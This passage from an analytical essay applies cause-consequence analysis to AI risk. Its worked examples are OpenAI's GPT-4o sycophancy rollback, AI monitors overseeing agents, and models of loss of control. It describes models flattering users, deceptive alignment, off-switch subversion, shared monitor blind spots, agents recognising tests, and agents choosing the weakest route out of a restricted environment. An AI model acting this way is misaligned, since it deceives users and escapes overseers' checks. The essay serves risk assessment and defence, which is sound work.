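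But the Delphi technique also relies on expert guesses, and Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend it. They also say that companies should at least attempt quantification. Analysts can also draw a cause-consequence diagram without calculating anything. Barrett and Baum report from the wider risk literature that such modelling is often most useful for new insights and better communication, not for the numbers.

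### Conditions for reconsidering

Koessler and Schuett expected that some of the excluded techniques might become more relevant. They would reconsider techniques for human reliability if, for example, employees had the routine task of overseeing a dangerous AI system. For hardware techniques, the group in which they place CCA, they give three examples of changes that would justify another look:

- companies introduce hardware-enabled mechanisms, such as safeguards built into AI chips;
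- one AI system keeps another, dangerous one in check;
- AI systems become part of critical infrastructure.

Carlucci and colleagues collected public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI that describe AI models monitoring the companies' own AI agents, and employees examining flagged cases and reviewing code written by agents. Human oversight has therefore become routine work, and AI systems do monitor other AI systems. It is debatable whether the current agents are "dangerous" in Koessler and Schuett's sense, but the monitors do check for attempts to get around restrictions. The study concerns agents inside AI companies and does not settle whether the conditions about chips and critical infrastructure hold.

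The condition about one AI checking another is enough reason to reconsider CCA. "Does the monitor flag the action?" and "Does an employee respond in time?" are natural condition boxes, and if the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, a shared blind spot could be a common-cause failure.

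## What the method shows about AI incidents and risk pathways

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The two post-mortems contain enough detail to try CCA on the incident. OpenAI did not use CCA, and the probabilities in the illustration that follows are invented.

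Analysts mostly use fault trees to work out what could go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation to the trees so that analysts can also use them to explain why something has gone wrong. It connects actual causes to minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the top event.

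### From training to release

The critical event is that OpenAI releases an overly flattering model to all users. This fits Nielsen's requirement fairly well, because the company would respond in the same way whichever mistake caused the release. It would have to notice the problem, limit the damage and restore an earlier version. The first gate in the fault tree is an AND gate, since two things must both happen before the release: training produces a flattering model, and OpenAI's checks fail to stop it.

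OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

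OpenAI's account supports neither an AND gate nor an OR gate, because the changes shifted a balance by degrees. An analyst could instead enter one event in the diagram, "the combined reward signals favour flattery", and list the changes beside it as possible contributors.

The other branch covers the checks before release. Results on the standard tests of skills and behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

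The cut set therefore has four members: a flattering model, no test for flattery, a favourable A/B result and a decision to go ahead despite the testers' doubts. The release would probably not have happened if any one of them had been absent.

The sources differ on how clear those doubts were. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If OpenAI is right, the testers needed a better way to identify what was bothering them, whereas the employees' account implies that they had identified it and needed more power to stop a launch.

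### User approval as a shared cause

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training and as one of the measures in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to approve of flattery in the moment, that tendency both trains the model to flatter and helps the flattering model pass the A/B tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but it discusses the A/B test separately, as a test that lacked the right signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and that the version trained this way was the one that stood out in A/B testing. Together, the two accounts strongly suggest a common-cause failure, although neither source uses the term. It matches one of Nielsen's four sources of such failures, an unrecognised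 dependence on a common element.

A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose users' quick ratings favour flattery in one update out of five. In those updates, training produces a flattering model half the time, and the A/B test approves such a model nine times in ten. In all other updates, training produces a flattering model one time in twenty, and the test approves it one time in five. The probability that a flattering model gets through is:

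0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.098

An analyst who overlooked the shared cause would multiply the average probability of a flattering model, 0.14, by the average probability of approval, 0.34, and get 0.048, about half the correct figure of 0.098. Running the A/B test on more users would barely help, because a larger group with the same preference would produce the same result with more statistical confidence. A separate test that caught four out of five flattering models, whatever users thought of them, would reduce the probability from 0.098 to about 0.02.

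The diagram also helps compare OpenAI's planned remedies. Sycophancy tests and letting testers' judgements block a launch both add checks that do not depend on user approval. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised in the first post-mortem, acts on the shared cause. A new trial phase with volunteers could repeat the original weakness if OpenAI relied on their ratings.

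### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. The consequence diagram then has three condition boxes:

| Condition box | What happened | Delay | Outcome if the answer had been no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI notice the problem? | Yes, by Sunday 27 April | about two days | Users keep the flattering model |
| Does an interim fix reduce the flattery? | Yes, by much of the effect, from late Sunday night | hours | Users get the full effect until the rollback |
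| Does the rollback succeed? | Yes, starting on Monday 28 April | about 24 hours | The update stays, softened by the interim fix |

The interim fix was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It was valuable because OpenAI then needed about a day to restore the old version without causing new problems, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

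Noticing the problem took the longest. OpenAI's monitoring relied partly on user feedback, so the shared cause could also affect this safeguard to some extent. But users could now complain in public, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the most vocal ones did so right away.

The table lacks a fourth question, which is whether the restored version is sound. OpenAI described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from March and was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in maths, science and coding. An analyst who wrote "safe" after a successful rollback would have ended the diagram too early.

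### What CAST would add

CAST (causal analysis based on system theory) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) first examined 100 incidents from a public database and identified seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. They then applied CAST to one of the incidents.

A health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model predicted future insurance costs as a substitute for medical needs. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, while doctors evaluated others above the 55th. But some groups underuse essential medical services, so their past claims understated their needs. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

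In their five-step analysis, Walsh and Schulker assembled the events, diagrammed who controlled what, asked how and why each person or component contributed to the loss, looked for flaws in the whole structure, and recommended changes. They found that administrators and engineers had no feedback on how well the model worked in practice. Doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias, so human review offered less protection than it seemed to.

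CCA could represent the doctors' review as a condition box and the bias as a shared cause. But CAST is better at explaining why people acted as they did. In the GPT-4o fault tree, "OpenAI launches despite the testers' doubts" is a basic event, so the branch stops there. A CAST analyst would also ask what information and incentives the decision-makers had. Part of the answer, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, is that the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. CCA is more useful for finding which failures had to coincide and where a faster response would have helped.

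### Models of future risks

CCA receives little attention in the recent literature on modelling AI risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the organisation SaferAI, includes "Cause–Consequence and Bow-Tie Analysis" as a single row in a table of techniques. The critical event in the paper's example is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The example lists causes, consequences and barriers, but no gates or delays, so it is really a bow tie.

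According to Touzet and colleagues, analysts can use fault trees to identify minimal cut sets, and so decide which combinations of failures to quantify and prevent first. Fault trees and event trees together can provide the causal structure for a calculation, although Touzet and colleagues would use other methods, such as Bayesian networks, to handle dependence between the steps. They doubt that anyone can list every harmful sequence for a general-purpose technology, and they warn that estimates may become less reliable if models routinely hide their abilities during tests.

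A preprint from June 2026 comes closer to a full cause-consequence diagram, without using the name. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) extends a bow tie with fault tree and event tree calculations. It has six threats:

- an AI that repeatedly improves itself
- an AI that seeks power and resources
- deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' goals
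- loss of corrigibility, which means that humans can no longer correct the AI
- subversion of the off switch
- malicious misuse by people.

The six consequences are collapse of infrastructure, economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent lock-in of non-human values, marginalisation of humans, and cascading failures across the world. The probabilities come from published expert estimates, though many of the preprint's figures for individual barriers are inferred from general statements. A simulation with 1,000 runs gives a median probability of 12.8% that humans lose control by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

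That interval is much too narrow for such uncertain inputs. The simulation draws each input independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. When the sensitivity analysis moves all six threat probabilities together, the result ranges from about 8.2% to 17.9%. Varying the effectiveness of alignment techniques moves it between 11.5% and 14.1%. Varying the effectiveness of international governance or shutdown mechanisms changes it by 5–6% of its value, and of access controls by about 4%.

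The preprint also treats the barriers as independent and acknowledges that this may underestimate correlated failures. In its central figures for deceptive alignment, the threat has a probability of 0.20 and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, which gives the path a probability of 0.027. But an AI that can deceive its developers in training might also deceive the people who monitor it. If all three barriers failed whenever the first one did, the path would have a probability of 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. This change alone would raise the total from about 12% to about 22%.

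The preprint's other main result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, is low mainly because loss of control has a low probability in the model. The formula multiplies each consequence by that probability. With the central figures it gives about 1.8, and without that factor it gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences. The abstract mistakenly presents the result as the severity once humans have lost control, and takes it as a sign that mitigation usually works.

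*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Its examples include fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, but not CCA. The paper notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, partly because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. However, modelling the dependencies is laborious, because five parameters have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

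### Gradual harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six catastrophic risks as flowcharts from hazard to event to consequence, without probabilities. In the scenario for gradual loss of control, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces human workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. Chin lists "AI displaces human labour" as the event, but explains that this risk has no single defining event. Chin recommends traditional techniques for linear risks and techniques such as STPA for non-linear ones like this.

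A threshold such as half of all workers losing their jobs would be a poor critical event, because nothing in particular happens at 50% and the safeguards that matter, such as new taxes or income support, would have to start working long before. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) presents a method that draws on fault and event trees, and similarly does not claim that the method covers diffuse risks such as labour market disruption.

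CCA is more useful when a gradual process ends in a sudden one. Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. Automated trading had spread over years, but one very large sell order helped to trigger the crash. An analyst could put that order at the centre of a diagram and ask whether other algorithms would also sell. The diagram would show the years of gradual change only as a higher probability that they would sell. This may be relevant to AI, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that loss of control will come "gradually, and then suddenly".

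Changing the scale of the analysis can also help identify a critical event. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update does not account for all of these cases, so they have no critical event at the level of the company. For a single user, however, there may be a clear critical event, such as telling the chatbot about thoughts of suicide. The condition boxes could then cover whether the model detects the danger and whether it directs the user to sources of help.

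### Copies that fail together

CCA is well suited to analyzing failures that many copies of a model share, if the analyst knows to look for them. Suppose three copies review each action of an AI agent, and each copy misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss about one harmful action in 1,000. But if half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they would all miss about one in 20, which is fifty times as many. Adding a fourth copy would hardly change this, because it would have the same blind spot.

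In the diagram, the analyst would extract the blind spot as a shared cause. Touzet and colleagues suggest another tool for correlated failures across AI agents, the copula, which is a mathematical function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together. An analyst can use a copula to represent the correlation without knowing its cause. Extraction requires the analyst to identify a specific cause, but the company can then see what to change. For example, it could use a different model as one of the reviewers.

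Neither the extracted cause nor the copula accounts for the copies influencing one another. For example, one agent might pass a mistaken belief to a second, which acts on it and passes the result back. CCA represents this kind of feedback poorly.

### Agents that adapt

Unlike a pump, an attacker or a capable AI agent may study the safeguards around it. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing messages, which attackers send to trick people into revealing passwords. The attackers learn from their first 100 failures before they make the next attempt. A simple model that treats each attempt as a separate event with the same chance of success therefore underestimates the risk of an eventual breach.

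CCA can represent some learning if the analyst draws several attempts in sequence and raises the chance of success each time. Jackson and colleagues consider it technically feasible to build such changes into a risk model, but warn that this adds many parameters and more uncertainty. They mention alternatives such as updating a static model often and simulating attackers and defenders as separate agents that respond to each other.

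The method is also harder to apply when an AI agent can choose its route. Suppose there are two ways out of a restricted computer environment, and the safeguards fail one time in ten on the first and one time in 100 on the second. If an accident is equally likely to take either route, the probability of failure is 0.055. An agent that knows the safeguards will take the first route, which raises the probability to 0.10. If the company then makes the first route almost impossible, the agent will switch to the second. The probabilities on the branches therefore depend on what the agent knows about the whole diagram, and every new safeguard can change them.

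A company can still use the diagram to look for the weakest route, as the agent would. But it should be wary of estimating the agent's chances from tests, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.
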